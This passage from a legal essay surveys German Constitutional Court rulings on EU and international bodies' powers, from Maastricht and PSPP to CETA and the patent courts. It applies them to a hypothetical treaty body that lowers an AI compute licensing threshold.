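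Gerhardt argued that the government and the Bundestag must be free to judge a doubtful EU act by what they know at the time, much as officials assess a risk, and that waiting for a good moment may be better than protesting at once. He pointed out that the Bundestag had heard the bank's president and followed the bank's actions during an intense public debate, and that its majority had then knowingly accepted the plan. He saw this as a democratic choice about how to handle the debt crisis, and thought that parliamentary groups that disagreed should have pressed the matter in the Bundestag.

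The other six judges had a serious reason for letting voters sue. An independent central bank has enough democratic legitimacy only for its core tasks, so when it goes beyond them no elected politician answers for the result. Gerhardt replied that citizens can use elections, parties and the media, which is a good answer but a weaker one if the Bundestag has not debated the matter in public. Hwang sides with the dissenters in *Ultra-vires-Rüge im Namen des Volkes*, where she argues that the PSPP judgment removes the limits on ultra vires review by appealing to the people.

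Gerhardt's distinction would matter for an AI treaty. If an international body lowered its licensing threshold and a Munich company had to stop training a model, the company could rely on its own freedom of occupation, so even Gerhardt would presumably have let its case proceed. He would not have allowed a case from a voter whose only objection was that the body had exceeded its mandate.

### The recovery fund and Müller's dissent

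In 2020 the EU's governments agreed on Next Generation EU, a fund to help their economies recover from the pandemic. The Commission could borrow up to €750 billion in 2018 prices, with €360 billion for loans to member states and €390 billion for spending, mostly grants. New borrowing had to stop by the end of 2026, and the Union must repay everything by the end of 2058. About 2,280 people, including Bernd Lucke, a founder of the party AfD, filed complaints with the Constitutional Court against the German statute approving the plan. Franz Mayer, a critic of the PSPP judgment, represented the Bundestag. The Court had refused in April 2021 to hold up ratification, so the Commission had been paying out money for more than a year when the judges ruled.

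The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 6 December 2022* (2022) rejected the complaints by six votes to one. The judges found no specific power in the EU treaties to borrow on the capital markets, and they ruled out borrowing for the Union's general budget. They nevertheless thought that borrowed money might count as "other revenue", which the treaties allow alongside the Union's own resources, its regular income from sources such as customs duties and national contributions. They named four conditions:

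1. The decision on own resources, which every member state must approve, has to authorise the borrowing.
2. The Union may use the money only for tasks that the member states have given it.
3. The borrowing must have limits on its amount and duration.
4. Other revenue may not exceed the total of own resources.

The judges doubted whether the fund met all of these conditions. The Union had relied on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits help in exceptional difficulties, but 37% of the money in the fund's main instrument was for climate goals and about €77.5 billion went to existing programmes unrelated to the pandemic. In 2021 the Union planned to commit €335 billion of borrowed money, against a regular budget of €154 billion. Borrowing stayed below regular spending only over the full seven-year budget period, at €750 billion against €1,074 billion.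 The judges decided that using the full period for this comparison was "not manifestly untenable", and so found no manifest breach.

The judges found no breach of constitutional identity either. The Bundestag had approved the fund by statute, and experts estimated that Germany would have to pay €21 to €28 billion a year in the worst case, if every other member state failed to pay. The federal budget was €557 billion in 2021. But the Bundestag must keep monitoring how the Union spends the money and how the risks develop, and act if the forecasts prove wrong.

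Justice Peter Müller agreed with most of the majority's account of the law but objected that the majority had not applied it. He argued that the majority had listed its doubts about the fund but then asked only whether the fund was legally defensible, instead of carefully interpreting the law as the Court's own case law requires. Müller pointed out that lawyers for EU institutions can always produce a reading that is not manifestly untenable. If that were enough, he wrote, the Court would in effect have abandoned ultra vires review.

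Müller did not think the four conditions would restrain future borrowing, because a time limit on one loan does not prevent the next. He also argued that a power to carry out a task does not include a power to borrow for it. On the majority's reasoning, he thought, the Union could run a second, debt-financed budget almost as large as the first for any task it already has. He wanted the judges at least to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. The majority thought this unnecessary because it had no reason to expect that court to read the Union's powers more narrowly, so the complaints would have failed anyway.

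Müller was right to criticise the majority's method. In the Honeywell order, the Court had promised to tolerate errors by the EU Court of Justice. The EU court had not ruled on the fund in 2022, so the German judges were instead tolerating the legal views of the Council and the Commission, which had designed it. Müller's fear that the Court was giving up on democracy is less convincing. Unlike the bond purchases, the fund could not start until every member state had approved it, and the Bundestag had voted for it. The majority denied that ratification could give the EU a power it lacked, but ratification probably made the judges more comfortable accepting the fund despite their doubts.

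Frankfurter Rundschau's *Corona-Krisenfonds ist rechtens* reports that Lucke was disappointed but welcomed the Court's emphasis that the borrowing was exceptional. Florian Toncar, a state secretary in the finance ministry, said the fund was not a blueprint for future programmes. The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) later dismissed a separate case by the AfD's parliamentary group because the group had not shown that it was entitled to sue.

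### Egenberger

Some expected a dispute about church employment to cause another clash with the EU Court of Justice. A Protestant agency had required church membership for a job, and an unsuccessful applicant, Vera Egenberger, sued for discrimination. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice held that national courts must be able to review whether such a requirement is justified. The Federal Labour Court then decided in Egenberger's favour, and the agency complained to the Constitutional Court. According to a comment on the law blog Verfassungsblog, the agency wanted the Constitutional Court to disregard the 2018 ruling as ultra vires and a violation of Germany's constitutional identity.

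The Constitutional Court decided the case on 29 September 2025 and published its order on 23 October. It held that the 2018 ruling was not ultra vires and that EU law kept its precedence. The agency still won because the labour judges had given too little weight to its right of religious self-determination when they applied the German equality statute, according to a summary by the Bosnian public law centre FCJP (2025). *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025), a Bundestag staff note, explains that the more a post matters to a church's religious identity, the more weight German courts must give the membership requirement relative to protection against discrimination. The Court can still test German law against the Basic Law wherever EU law does not fully determine it, so it could rule for the agency without contradicting the EU Court of Justice.

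Verfassungsblog's *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (2025) presents the order as part of a consistent turn towards a more EU-friendly approach. That seems fair, although the Court did not give up any of its powers. Another comment on Verfassungsblog notes that the judges listed the Solange reservation, the old condition about fundamental rights, among the grounds on which EU law may exceptionally lose its precedence. The EU Court of Justice did not relax its scrutiny of church employers either. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-258/24* (2026) held that a Catholic association cannot dismiss an employee solely for leaving the Church.

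German judges would find it harder to avoid a conflict over an AI threshold in this way. They can weigh whether a requirement is "justified", but a company's training run is either above a numerical limit or below it. They would have comparable discretion only if the treaty let national authorities grant exceptions or decide how to enforce the limit.

### The pandemic bond programme and the new rule for complaints

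Campaigners thought the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP), the European Central Bank's second large bond-buying programme, was easier to attack than the first, the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). In 2020 the Court had cleared the PSPP of financing governments, mainly because purchases were limited to 33% of each bond issue and allocated by capital share. Bündnis Bürgerwille's *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)* argues that the PEPP met neither condition and was therefore presumably unconstitutional. But Bentzien (2026), in *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB*, reports that PEPP purchases did follow the capital shares.

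The Federal Constitutional Court (2026) did not reach this argument because it dismissed two challenges as inadmissible in an order published on 12 November 2026. The AfD had brought one as a dispute between state organs, and a group of citizens and companies had brought the other as a constitutional complaint. Bentzien reports that Markus Kerber was the group's lawyer and that the central banks still held €1,259 billion of bonds from the programme.

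Under the Court's new rule, a complaint claiming that an EU act is ultra vires must engage with the relevant institutions' arguments about the disputed power. The view of the government, the Bundestag and, where applicable, the Bundesrat is an important factor if they have examined the measure in substance and considered whether it exceeds the Union's powers. A complaint that does not address their reasoned position is inadmissible, however good its other arguments are. The judges found that neither of the two challenges had addressed it sufficiently.

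The rule strengthens the government and the Bundestag majority, and indirectly the EU institution whose act they have defended. Opposition parties and private complainants have to do more before the judges will consider the merits. This is a little odd, because such complaints accuse the government and the Bundestag of neglecting their responsibility for integration, and the reasoning of those same bodies now counts against the complainants. The rule also makes suing more expensive, since a complainant needs a lawyer who can work through ministry statements, committee papers and resolutions as well as EU law.

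The Court can defend the rule by arguing that voters can hold the government and the Bundestag accountable for their view but cannot do the same with judges. Complainants must respond to that view but may argue that it is wrong. The Bundestag benefits from the rule only if it has examined the measure, since otherwise it has no reasoned position for the complaint to address. The rule therefore gives the Bundestag a reason to hold the debates that the Court has demanded since the Lisbon ruling.

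In 2014, Gerhardt wanted the judges to respect a political judgement of this kind, though he would not have let voters bring such cases at all. Müller might see this as another step in the retreat he described, because well-advised institutions can prepare a reasoned position for every controversial act. Both would have a point. Much depends on how thorough an examination the judges require, and a few standard paragraphs in a government paper should not be enough.

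The Court stated the rule for ultra vires complaints in general, so it would probably also apply to a company challenging an AI body. If the Bundestag had examined a lower threshold and explained why the treaty allowed it, the company would have to answer that explanation in its first submission.

### Sixteen disputes since 1993

The table counts each dispute once, together with any interim orders and follow-up cases.

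| Years | Dispute | Outcome | The Court found against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Maastricht Treaty | Challenge failed | Nobody |
| 2009 | Lisbon Treaty | Treaty passed, accompanying statute failed | German legislature |
| 2010 | Honeywell | Complaint failed | Nobody |
| 2011 | Loans to Greece and the first euro rescue fund | Complaints failed | Nobody |
| 2012–2014 | European Stability Mechanism (ESM) and Fiscal Treaty | Germany could ratify, but the Greens won on the Bundestag's right to information | German government |
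| 2015 | Extradition to Italy | Complaint succeeded | German court |
| 2014–2016 | OMT | Challenges failed after a referral | Nobody |
| 2019 | Common supervision and winding-up of banks (banking union) | Complaints failed | Nobody |
| 2020–2021 | Unified Patent Court | First act of approval void, second survived | German legislature |
| 2020–2021 | PSPP | Complaints partly succeeded, enforcement refused | **European Central Bank and EU Court of Justice**, German government and Bundestag |
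| 2021–2022 | CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada | Challenges failed | Nobody |
| 2022 | Legal protection at the European Patent Office | Complaints inadmissible | Nobody |
| 2022–2023 | Recovery fund | Challenges failed | Nobody |
| 2024 | Minimum share of votes in European Parliament elections | Challenges failed | Nobody |
| 2025 | Egenberger | Complaint succeeded | German court |
| 2026 | PEPP | Challenges inadmissible | Nobody |

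Only the PSPP dispute ended with a finding that an international body had exceeded its powers. Five others ended with a finding against a German institution alone, and ten with no finding against anyone. Complainants have therefore done better when they challenged how Germany took part in integration than when they challenged an international body's actions.

The totals depend partly on how one divides up the cases. *Rebels Without a Cause* describes how the OMT question began as part of the ESM case. The European Central Bank announced its plan a week before the Court refused, in September 2012, to halt the ESM and the Fiscal Treaty, so the judges later split the case in two. Adding older and smaller cases would change the proportions, but the PSPP ruling would remain the only finding against an international body.

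The table is a poor measure of how lenient the judges are. The Irish Times' *Top German court dismisses challenges to EU crisis fund* (2022) notes that many of the challenges since 2010 came from the same people, who fear that German taxpayers will have to pay other countries' debts. A group that sues over every new programme will lose often, whatever standard the judges apply. The table also lists Honeywell, where the judges explained why the EU Court of Justice had stayed within its powers, alongside the PEPP, where they never examined the programme's legality.

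A failed challenge may also change what an institution does later. The Court let OMT and the recovery fund pass on conditions, and officials planning the next programme would be unwise to ignore them. Petersen's *Karlsruhe Not Only Barks, But Finally Bites* traces this influence back to the Solange decisions, which started the EU Court of Justice's case law on fundamental rights. The effect is hard to measure, because nobody can list the programmes that officials dropped or redesigned for fear of a case in Karlsruhe. The PEPP campaigners' complaint suggests the effect is limited, since a condition has little force if the judges do not check whether later programmes meet it.

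The Court's demands on parliament have also changed. In *Breaking with Lisbon*, Knecht reads the 2024 decision on European elections as a new approach to EU democracy and to the responsibility for integration. The table lists that decision only as another failed challenge.

Few of the sixteen disputes concerned bodies outside the Union's institutions, such as the patent court and the European Patent Office. The Court made no finding against any of them, but so few cases are a weak basis for predicting how it would rule in a new one.

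## Whether the limits apply to treaty bodies outside the European Union

The Maastricht, Lisbon and PSPP rulings all concern the European Union. An international body that sets thresholds for AI would probably include countries outside the Union, such as the United States or China, so its German critics could rely on these rulings only if the limits apply to other organisations too.

One view is that the limits follow from democracy and therefore also apply to treaty bodies outside the Union. They rest on Articles 20, 38 and 79(3) of the Basic Law, none of which mentions the Union. German voters who cannot vote out the people who made a rule have the same complaint whether the rule comes from the Union or from another treaty body. It would also be odd if parliament could transfer powers by an ordinary statute under Article 24(1) that it could not transfer by amending the Basic Law.

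The opposing view is that the Court was reacting to the unusual depth of European integration. The Union has powers in most fields of policy, its law applies directly and takes precedence, and its court tends to interpret those powers broadly. An organisation with one narrow task threatens the Bundestag much less, even if it decides some things by majority. The text of the Basic Law gives this view some support, because Article 23 sets conditions for transfers to the Union that Article 24(1) does not repeat.

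Under both views, no treaty may touch the core that Article 79(3) protects. They differ on whether a transfer needs the votes of two thirds of the Bundestag, how often parliament must consent again, and whether any voter can sue when the body exceeds its powers.

### Air traffic charges and NATO's strategy

Eurocontrol, founded by a treaty of 1960, coordinates air traffic control in Europe and collects charges from aircraft operators. Several operators sued over their bills in German administrative courts, which held that they had no jurisdiction and that the operators had to sue in Belgium, where Eurocontrol has its headquarters. The operators then complained to the Constitutional Court, relying on Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which opens the courts to anyone whose rights public authority has violated.

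On 23 June 1981 the Court rejected the complaints. It held that Article 19(4) covers only German public authority. It also held that Germany could transfer powers to Eurocontrol under Article 24(1) and leave disputes to the Belgian courts, which offered adequate protection. The Court said that a transfer needs a statute, but that parliament need not pass another one for each later step if the founding treaty already lays down the course of those steps clearly enough.

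Twelve years later, the same idea was central to the Maastricht ruling. When the Federal Constitutional Court restated the ban on blanket authorisations in its 2020 order on the Unified Patent Court, the first precedent it cited was Eurocontrol (para 140). The court had already applied the ban to an air traffic agency, so the ban cannot be just a reaction to how deeply the Union is integrated. The 1981 case is little guide to how strict the ban is outside the Union, though, because the operators mainly wanted a German court to hear their case.

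The Court was more lenient in a case about NATO. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 commits its members to help each other against an armed attack. In April 1999 the allies' leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept, which added operations to manage crises even when no member had been attacked. The German government agreed to it without asking the Bundestag to approve it by law. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a forerunner of Die Linke, challenged this in a dispute between state organs. It argued that the governments had in substance rewritten the treaty, so Article 59(2) required parliament's consent.

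The Court rejected the application on 22 November 2001. It held that the allies had developed the treaty without amending it, and that the government may take part in such development without a new statute. But the government would violate the Bundestag's rights if it helped extend the treaty beyond what the act of approval authorises. Germany also could not take part if the alliance stopped serving peace, the purpose for which Article 24(2) lets Germany join a system of collective security.

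Under the Lisbon ruling, by contrast, a German representative needs a statute before agreeing to a general bridging decision, even though every other government must also agree. This difference supports the view that the Court asks more of the Union than of other organisations. But NATO's Strategic Concept created no duties for people in Germany, the allies decided by consensus, and the Bundestag still had to approve each deployment of German soldiers. A body that could impose a licensing duty on companies by majority vote would have none of these features, so it could not count on the same leniency. The Court has since faced a similar question about the World Health Organization's rules.

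### The Unified Patent Court and its ties to the Union

In its 2020 decision on the Unified Patent Court, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the stricter rules of Article 23 of the Basic Law also apply to an organisation outside the European Union if its treaty supplements the EU's programme of integration or is otherwise closely tied to it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, governments could avoid these rules by setting up separate bodies to do the work of EU institutions (para 121).

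No single criterion decides whether a treaty is closely tied to the Union. The Court looks at the whole arrangement and gave several indications (para 125):

- The EU treaties or EU legislation already provide for the organisation.
- EU institutions are a driving force behind the project or help to run it.
- Only the Union and its member states can be parties.
- The organisation's purpose is bound up with a policy for which the Union has powers.
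- The governments chose a separate treaty because they could not get the necessary majorities for an EU law. The judges gave this indication particular emphasis.

The patent court met nearly all of these criteria. The EU treaties already contained a procedure for giving patent disputes to the EU Court of Justice, but it required unanimity and ratification, and the states had never managed to use it. Only EU members could join the new court. Two EU regulations on a unitary patent could not take effect until the court's treaty did.

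The treaty needed a two-thirds majority because it moved a class of disputes from German courts to an international court. Article 92 of the Basic Law gives judicial power to the federal courts and the courts of the Länder, so such a treaty amends the Basic Law in substance without altering its words. The judges added that a transfer needs no new two-thirds vote if an existing authorisation, passed with that majority, already implies it (para 129). New powers for the Union or a body closely tied to it generally do need one, for instance if they displace the federal legislature's powers.

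The judges also counted the patent court's Administrative Committee as a holder of transferred powers, because it can amend the court's statute and adopt its rules of procedure (para 143). These procedural rules are much less intrusive than a threshold that decides which companies need a licence. If the power to amend them is a sovereign power, the power to amend such a threshold would be an even clearer case, provided the new figure took effect in Germany automatically.

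Justices König, Langenfeld and Maidowski dissented. They agreed that voters can complain when parliament gives away the substance of its powers or when an EU body exceeds its mandate, but argued that neither had happened. The Bundestag had decided to create the patent court, and the size of its majority did not change how much power it kept. Parliament could also repair a procedural mistake by voting again, which is impossible when a transfer violates constitutional identity. Anyone who lost a case in the patent court could have the act of approval reviewed by challenging the enforcement of the judgment in Germany.

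The dissenters expected the ruling to make the Bundestag seek a two-thirds majority for nearly every transfer as a precaution, including transfers that used to need only an ordinary statute under Article 24(1). They thought this would obstruct democratic decisions, since a democracy must also be able to decide by narrow majorities (dissent, para 20).

The majority answered that a state cannot easily take back a power it has transferred. If the act of approval were void, every later judgment of the patent court would be ultra vires in Germany. That is a strong practical reason to check the vote before the treaty takes effect, rather than after companies have relied on hundreds of judgments. But the dissenters have the better argument about Article 38, whose wording gave little support even to the Maastricht complaint.

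Germany quickly repaired the mistake. Kluwer Patent Blog's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses appeals against the EPO's system of appeals* (2023) notes that the country joined with the required two-thirds majority. According to Digital Watch's *German Constitutional Court decides on the EU Agreement*, the judges dismissed the new complaints as inadmissible in 2021 because the complainants had not sufficiently substantiated a possible violation of fundamental rights. The Federal President could then sign, and the patent court opened in June 2023.

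A worldwide AI treaty would have few of the ties to the Union that the Court listed, since countries outside the Union could join and it would not have to follow a failed attempt at an EU law. Its purpose would overlap with the Union's own AI legislation, but that alone would probably not be enough for the limits to apply. The result would be different if a group of EU states founded their own AI authority after failing to agree on an EU law. That authority would closely resemble the patent court, so the Bundestag would be wise to seek a two-thirds majority.

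### The European Patent Office and the duty to keep watching

Despite its similar name, the European Patent Office is a separate, older body with no comparable tie to the Union. It belongs to an organisation of 38 states, including several outside the Union, and grants patents that have the same effect as national ones. Its rules come closer to a movable threshold than anything in the patent court's treaty. An Administrative Council, with one representative for each state, can amend the Implementing Regulations. These form part of the European Patent Convention, but the Convention prevails if the two conflict. The council has used this power several times, including in 2016, when it reorganised the boards that hear appeals against the Office's decisions.

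Between 2010 and 2015, companies that had lost patent disputes before the European Patent Office's boards of appeal filed five constitutional complaints. They argued that the appeal system had general and obvious defects. Until the boards were reformed, they belonged to the administration of the Office whose decisions they reviewed. The Office's president proposed their members for appointment and could propose disciplinary action against them.

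The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed all five complaints as inadmissible in November 2022. Some of the companies were based in Australia, the United States, Britain and Switzerland, and companies from outside the Union cannot rely on most of the rights in the Basic Law. The others had challenged the Office's decisions directly. In 2018 the judge in charge of the case had warned them that this might no longer be possible. They could have argued instead that the German government and the Bundestag had tolerated a system with too little legal protection, but they did not change their approach.

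The Court had never expressly decided whether the standards for complaints about the Union also apply to organisations under Article 24(1). In this case it held that they do. Article 23 was modelled on Article 24, and its third sentence essentially codifies the limits that the Court had already developed for Article 24(1), beginning with Solange I. This weakens the textual argument for treating the Union as a special case, because many of the rules for the Union are the general rules in a stricter form.

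Under the order, once Germany has joined such an organisation, the government and the Bundestag must also continuously monitor how it carries out its programme. If its protection of fundamental rights falls below the minimum, they must try to close the gap, if necessary by amending the treaty. They must in principle use any legal or political means they have against acts that the treaty does not cover, and limit the domestic effects of those acts for as long as they last. This duty resembles the one in the PSPP judgment, which the judges cited for it.

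In practice the duty leaves German institutions a great deal of room. They violate it only if they do nothing, choose measures that are evidently unsuitable or completely inadequate, or fall considerably short of the necessary protection. An organisation's mistakes in individual cases do not void the German act of approval, but a structural defect that comes from the act itself can make it unconstitutional later, even if it was sound when parliament passed it.

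Kluwer Patent Blog concluded that Germany is now stuck with its patent treaties and described later complaints as more or less undesired "buyer's remorse". This fairly summarises the complainants' chances but overstates the law, because the duty to monitor an organisation would be pointless if everything were settled when Germany joined.

Nobody asked the Court whether the Administrative Council should be able to amend the regulations at all, so the Court did not endorse that power. Its order concerns fundamental rights, and it did not decide whether every voter may sue under Article 38 when an organisation like the Patent Office exceeds its mandate. For such organisations, the Court could still distinguish, as Justice Gerhardt wanted in 2014, between a company whose own rights suffer and a voter who objects only to the breach of mandate.

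The ban on blanket authorisations and the minimum protection of rights apply to any organisation that receives German powers. The general two-thirds requirement applies only to the European Union and bodies closely tied to it, and the Court has imposed the detailed consent rules of the Lisbon ruling only on the Union. This division makes sense because democracy requires limits, but the procedures can vary with how much power is transferred. It is harder to apply to a body with strong power over a narrow task.

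### CETA's Joint Committee

The Court has come closest to dealing with such a body in the disputes over CETA, Canada's trade agreement with the EU and its member states. The agreement creates a Joint Committee, chaired by Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner, which is responsible for all questions about how the agreement works. Its decisions bind both sides, subject to any necessary internal procedures. It can issue interpretations of the agreement that bind its tribunals, and add new kinds of rights to the agreement's definition of intellectual property.

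Above all, Article 30.2(2) lets the committee amend the protocols and most of the annexes, which make up the largest part of the agreement. The parties "may approve" such a decision under their internal rules, but the article does not make clear whether it can take effect without their approval. The annexes on a few sensitive subjects, including investment and financial services, are exempt from this procedure.

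More than 193,000 people joined constitutional complaints against CETA, and the Bundestag group of Die Linke brought a dispute between state organs. They argued that the EU lacked the power to conclude parts of the agreement and that its committees would take decisions without any German representative. The case was urgent because the EU's ministers planned to vote on 18 October 2016 to apply CETA provisionally, before national parliaments had ratified it. The complainants asked for an injunction to stop the German representative from agreeing.

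The judges heard the case on 12 October and ruled the next day. The Court stops a proposed treaty immediately only if it would obviously and irreversibly violate the Basic Law. Otherwise it compares the harm of wrongly blocking the treaty with the harm of wrongly allowing it (EU Law Analysis, 2016). The Court thought that wrongly blocking CETA would do serious and probably irreversible damage, more political than economic, because other countries would stop regarding Germany and the Union as reliable partners. It thought that wrongly allowing CETA would do less harm, provided that Germany took precautions (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016).

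The Court therefore refused the injunction but set three conditions for Germany's consent, which its press release lists:

1. Provisional application may cover only those parts of CETA that lie indisputably within the Union's competences.
2. Until the Court decides the main case, decisions of the Joint Committee must have sufficient democratic legitimacy.
3. Germany must be able to end provisional application on its own.

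To meet the second condition, the judges suggested an agreement that the Union would support a change to an annex only if all member state governments had approved it. The Union had done something similar in an air transport agreement with the United States. IISD's commentary *Only a Brief Pause for Breath* notes that EU lawyers disagree about whether the Council had to approve CETA unanimously, as the Court assumed.

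In the end, the delay came from Belgium, where the region of Wallonia refused its permission for more than a week. Germany consented on 28 October, and the ministers attached 38 statements and declarations to the decision. Three of them dealt with the Federal Constitutional Court's concerns. In statement 18, the Commission said it did not intend to propose any amendment or binding interpretation of CETA until the German proceedings were over. Under statement 19, the Union and its members would decide by common accord on Joint Committee decisions within the member states' competence. In statement 21, Germany and Austria declared that they could end provisional application themselves. Opponents argued that this was not enough and asked for new injunctions, but the Court rejected their applications on 7 December 2016.

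The court decided the main case in February 2022. By then, CETA had applied provisionally for more than four years and 15 EU states had ratified it. The judges found the challenge to provisional application unfounded. They dismissed the rest as inadmissible because signing had no direct legal effect on the complainants, the Council had not yet decided to conclude the agreement, and the Bundestag had not yet passed an act approving it.

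The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) said it "appears doubtful" whether the Joint Committee's decisions would have the democratic legitimation and oversight that Article 20 requires. The committee can act only by mutual consent, so Canada cannot outvote the Union, but the Union can agree to something that Germany opposes. The judges did not resolve the doubt because the statements attached to the decision ruled out this danger during provisional application.

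That reasoning has two weak points. Declaration 18 protected Germany only while the proceedings lasted, so that protection ended with the Court's own decision. As worded, Statement 19 covers only matters within the competence of the member states, but the judges concluded from its history and context that the Union needs common accord for any position it takes in the committee. This is a generous interpretation of one sentence, and nobody outside Germany has to accept it. The interpretation has mattered more since 2017, when the EU Court of Justice held that nearly everything in a similar agreement with Singapore fell within the Union's exclusive competence.

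The judges had to assess the German vote of October 2016, so they considered what the decision reasonably meant at the time and treated later practice as irrelevant. German institutions must still oppose any later measure that exceeds the limits, and Germany can end provisional application as a last resort. This reasoning is consistent, but it means the Court has never examined an actual decision of the Joint Committee.

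The consumer organisation foodwatch, which had started one of the complaints, still celebrated the ruling. Its *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022) overstates the result by announcing that the committee may not decide without the German government and the Bundestag. The Court relied on the consent of Germany's representative in the Council, who belongs to the government, and did not require a vote in the Bundestag. Its finding also covers only the period of provisional application.

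Even so, the judges' doubts help critics of an AI body more than the outcome suggests. Article 30.6 of CETA says that the agreement imposes no obligations on private persons and that nobody can invoke it directly in domestic courts. The Joint Committee could therefore bind the parties, but not a German company. If the committee's legitimacy was already doubtful, an AI body could not avoid the same doubt merely by addressing its lower threshold to governments rather than companies. The court left the doubt open, however, and may later decide that it was unfounded.

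### When the Union holds the seat

Much of the difficulty with CETA arose because Germany is a party to the agreement, but only representatives of the Union and of Canada sit on the Joint Committee. The same could happen with an AI treaty, since the Union already regulates AI and would probably join, either alone or together with its member states.

Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs what the Union's representative may say in a treaty body. When the body is about to take a decision with legal effects, the Commission proposes a position, the Council adopts it, and the representative must put it forward. Unless the EU treaties provide otherwise, the Council decides by qualified majority. That generally means at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population, so Germany cannot block a position alone.

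A long chain connects a German voter to the international body's decision. The voter elects the Bundestag, which chooses the chancellor and can give the government its opinion on EU business. A minister or official then votes in the Council, the Council instructs the Commission, and the Commission's representative negotiates with the other parties. The German position can fail in the Council even if the Bundestag was unanimous. If the international body also decides by majority, the Union can then be outvoted there.

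| Who votes for Germany in the body | How the position comes about | Can Germany alone stop a lower threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, in a body that needs unanimity | German government decides | Yes |
| Germany, in a body that votes by majority | German government decides | No |
| The Union, under the normal rule of Article 218(9) | Council decides by qualified majority | No, even if the body needs unanimity |
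| The Union, with common accord as the Court understood it for CETA | All member states agree | Yes, if the body cannot act without the Union |

The Federal Constitutional Court keeps some control over this process. Germany's representative in the Council exercises German public authority and remains bound by the Basic Law, so the court treated the vote for CETA's provisional application as open to challenge by voters. But if the representative votes against a lower AI threshold and loses, there is no German act of consent to challenge. A complainant would have to argue that the government or the Bundestag did too little afterwards, and the PSPP case showed that even a small response can satisfy the court.

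Critics can reply that Germans are also represented in the Union, through their ministers and the European Parliament. The Parliament must usually consent to a major treaty before the Union joins, but under Article 218(9) it does not vote on the positions the Union takes in a treaty body. It therefore has the least say when a committee would change the threshold.

Common accord would give Germany its veto back, and it would give one to each of the 26 other governments. For a trade annex, the drawback is mostly delay. But an AI body may want to lower its threshold quickly because a new training method has made smaller models dangerous. One reluctant member state could then keep the Union from agreeing and, if the body needed the Union's agreement to act, hold up the change for every country in the treaty.

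## Whether a moved threshold applies a treaty or changes it

An AI body reacts more slowly to new dangers the more often governments and parliaments have to approve a new threshold. The Bundestag would not have to vote again if its original act of approval already covered the new threshold. The original act covers it if the body is applying the treaty, because the body is then using a power that parliament has granted, but if the body changes the treaty, it goes beyond what parliament agreed to and parliament must act again.

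Whether a moved threshold applies the treaty or changes it depends on how the treaty defines the treaty body's task, so the new figure alone is not enough to tell. Suppose the AI treaty sets its licensing threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps), in an annex that the treaty body may change. If the body cuts the threshold to 10²⁵, it could be either applying the treaty or changing it.

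### The case for each reading

Supporters of the body can argue that parliament approved the clause on lowering the threshold together with the threshold itself, so a lower figure carries out parliament's decision. The Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in the Eurocontrol and NATO cases, where later steps within the agreed programme needed no new statute.

The treaty's effect changes even if the threshold stays the same. As training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with less computation, so more of the dangerous ones will fall below the threshold. If parliament wanted to require licences for models with certain abilities, lowering the threshold preserves its decision.

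The Court accepted a version of this argument in 1978, in a dispute about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Under the Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a plant only if its operator had taken the precautions that the state of science and technology required. Critics thought that such an open phrase left the essential decisions to officials. The Court held that parliament had to decide whether Germany would use nuclear power, and that it had done so. A rigid safety standard in the statute would have protected people less well, because officials could not have adapted it to new knowledge.

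Kalkar is a good precedent for flexible safety rules but a weaker one for flexible treaties. The officials who applied the Atomic Energy Act answered to ministers, who answered to parliament. Parliament could amend the Act if it disliked the results, but it cannot amend a treaty without the agreement of the other states.

Opponents of the body can argue that the number is the most important part of the rule, because it determines who has to obey. A threshold of 10²⁶ might cover a few very large companies, while one of 10²³ could reach small firms and university laboratories, which a Member who voted for the higher threshold never agreed to license. Opponents can also argue that putting the figure in an annex should make no difference, since the negotiators choose what goes there. Otherwise governments could move every contested point into an annex and let a committee settle it after parliament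 had voted.

Neither argument fits every case. The clause that allows changes to the threshold would have no purpose if every new figure changed the treaty, but if none did, parliament would have agreed in advance to any threshold, even zero.

### Mandate, distance and rights

The precision of the mandate matters here, as it does for the ban on blanket authorisations. A new figure is easier to treat as an application of the treaty if the body may lower the threshold only to the level at which agreed tests show that models give substantial help in making biological weapons. The body would then be settling facts, as the majority of member states was when applying the currency's entry criteria in the Maastricht case. Article 80 of the Basic Law, which limits how vaguely a statute may empower a German minister, is a useful comparison, although it does not cover international bodies. A clause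 too vague to empower a minister is arguably too vague to empower an international committee.

If the treaty set a minimum threshold, Members would know the most far-reaching rule they could be accepting. A limit on each single cut protects them less, because ten successive halvings reduce a threshold more than a thousandfold. The treaty could combine the two, for example by allowing cuts of up to half at a time but no threshold below 10²⁴. To go lower, the governments would have to amend the treaty with the Bundestag's approval.

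The third consideration is whose rights the new figure affects. Under the Wesentlichkeitslehre, a doctrine the Court developed mainly in the 1970s, parliament must settle essential matters itself, above all those essential to the exercise of fundamental rights. It may leave details to others, but the more deeply a rule interferes with people's rights, the more of it parliament has to write. Critics have long complained that the doctrine gives no firm measure of what is essential, but it still helps to compare one new threshold with another.

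A licensing duty restricts a large company's freedom to practise an occupation, which parliament may regulate fairly freely. Once the threshold falls far enough to cover university researchers, the duty also affects the freedom of research in Article 5(3). The Basic Law does not expressly allow parliament to restrict that freedom, so only other constitutional interests, such as the protection of life, can justify limits on it. Lowering the threshold to cover researchers for the first time is therefore more likely to need a new decision by parliament than an equally large cut that adds a few more companies.

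Criminal penalties would raise the requirements further. In 2016 the Court struck down a penal provision in the Beef Labelling Act because it let a ministry decide by regulation which breaches of European labelling rules were punishable. The same objection would be stronger if Germany punished unlicensed training with imprisonment and a vote abroad could extend the offence to new people, because the decision would no longer rest with a German body.

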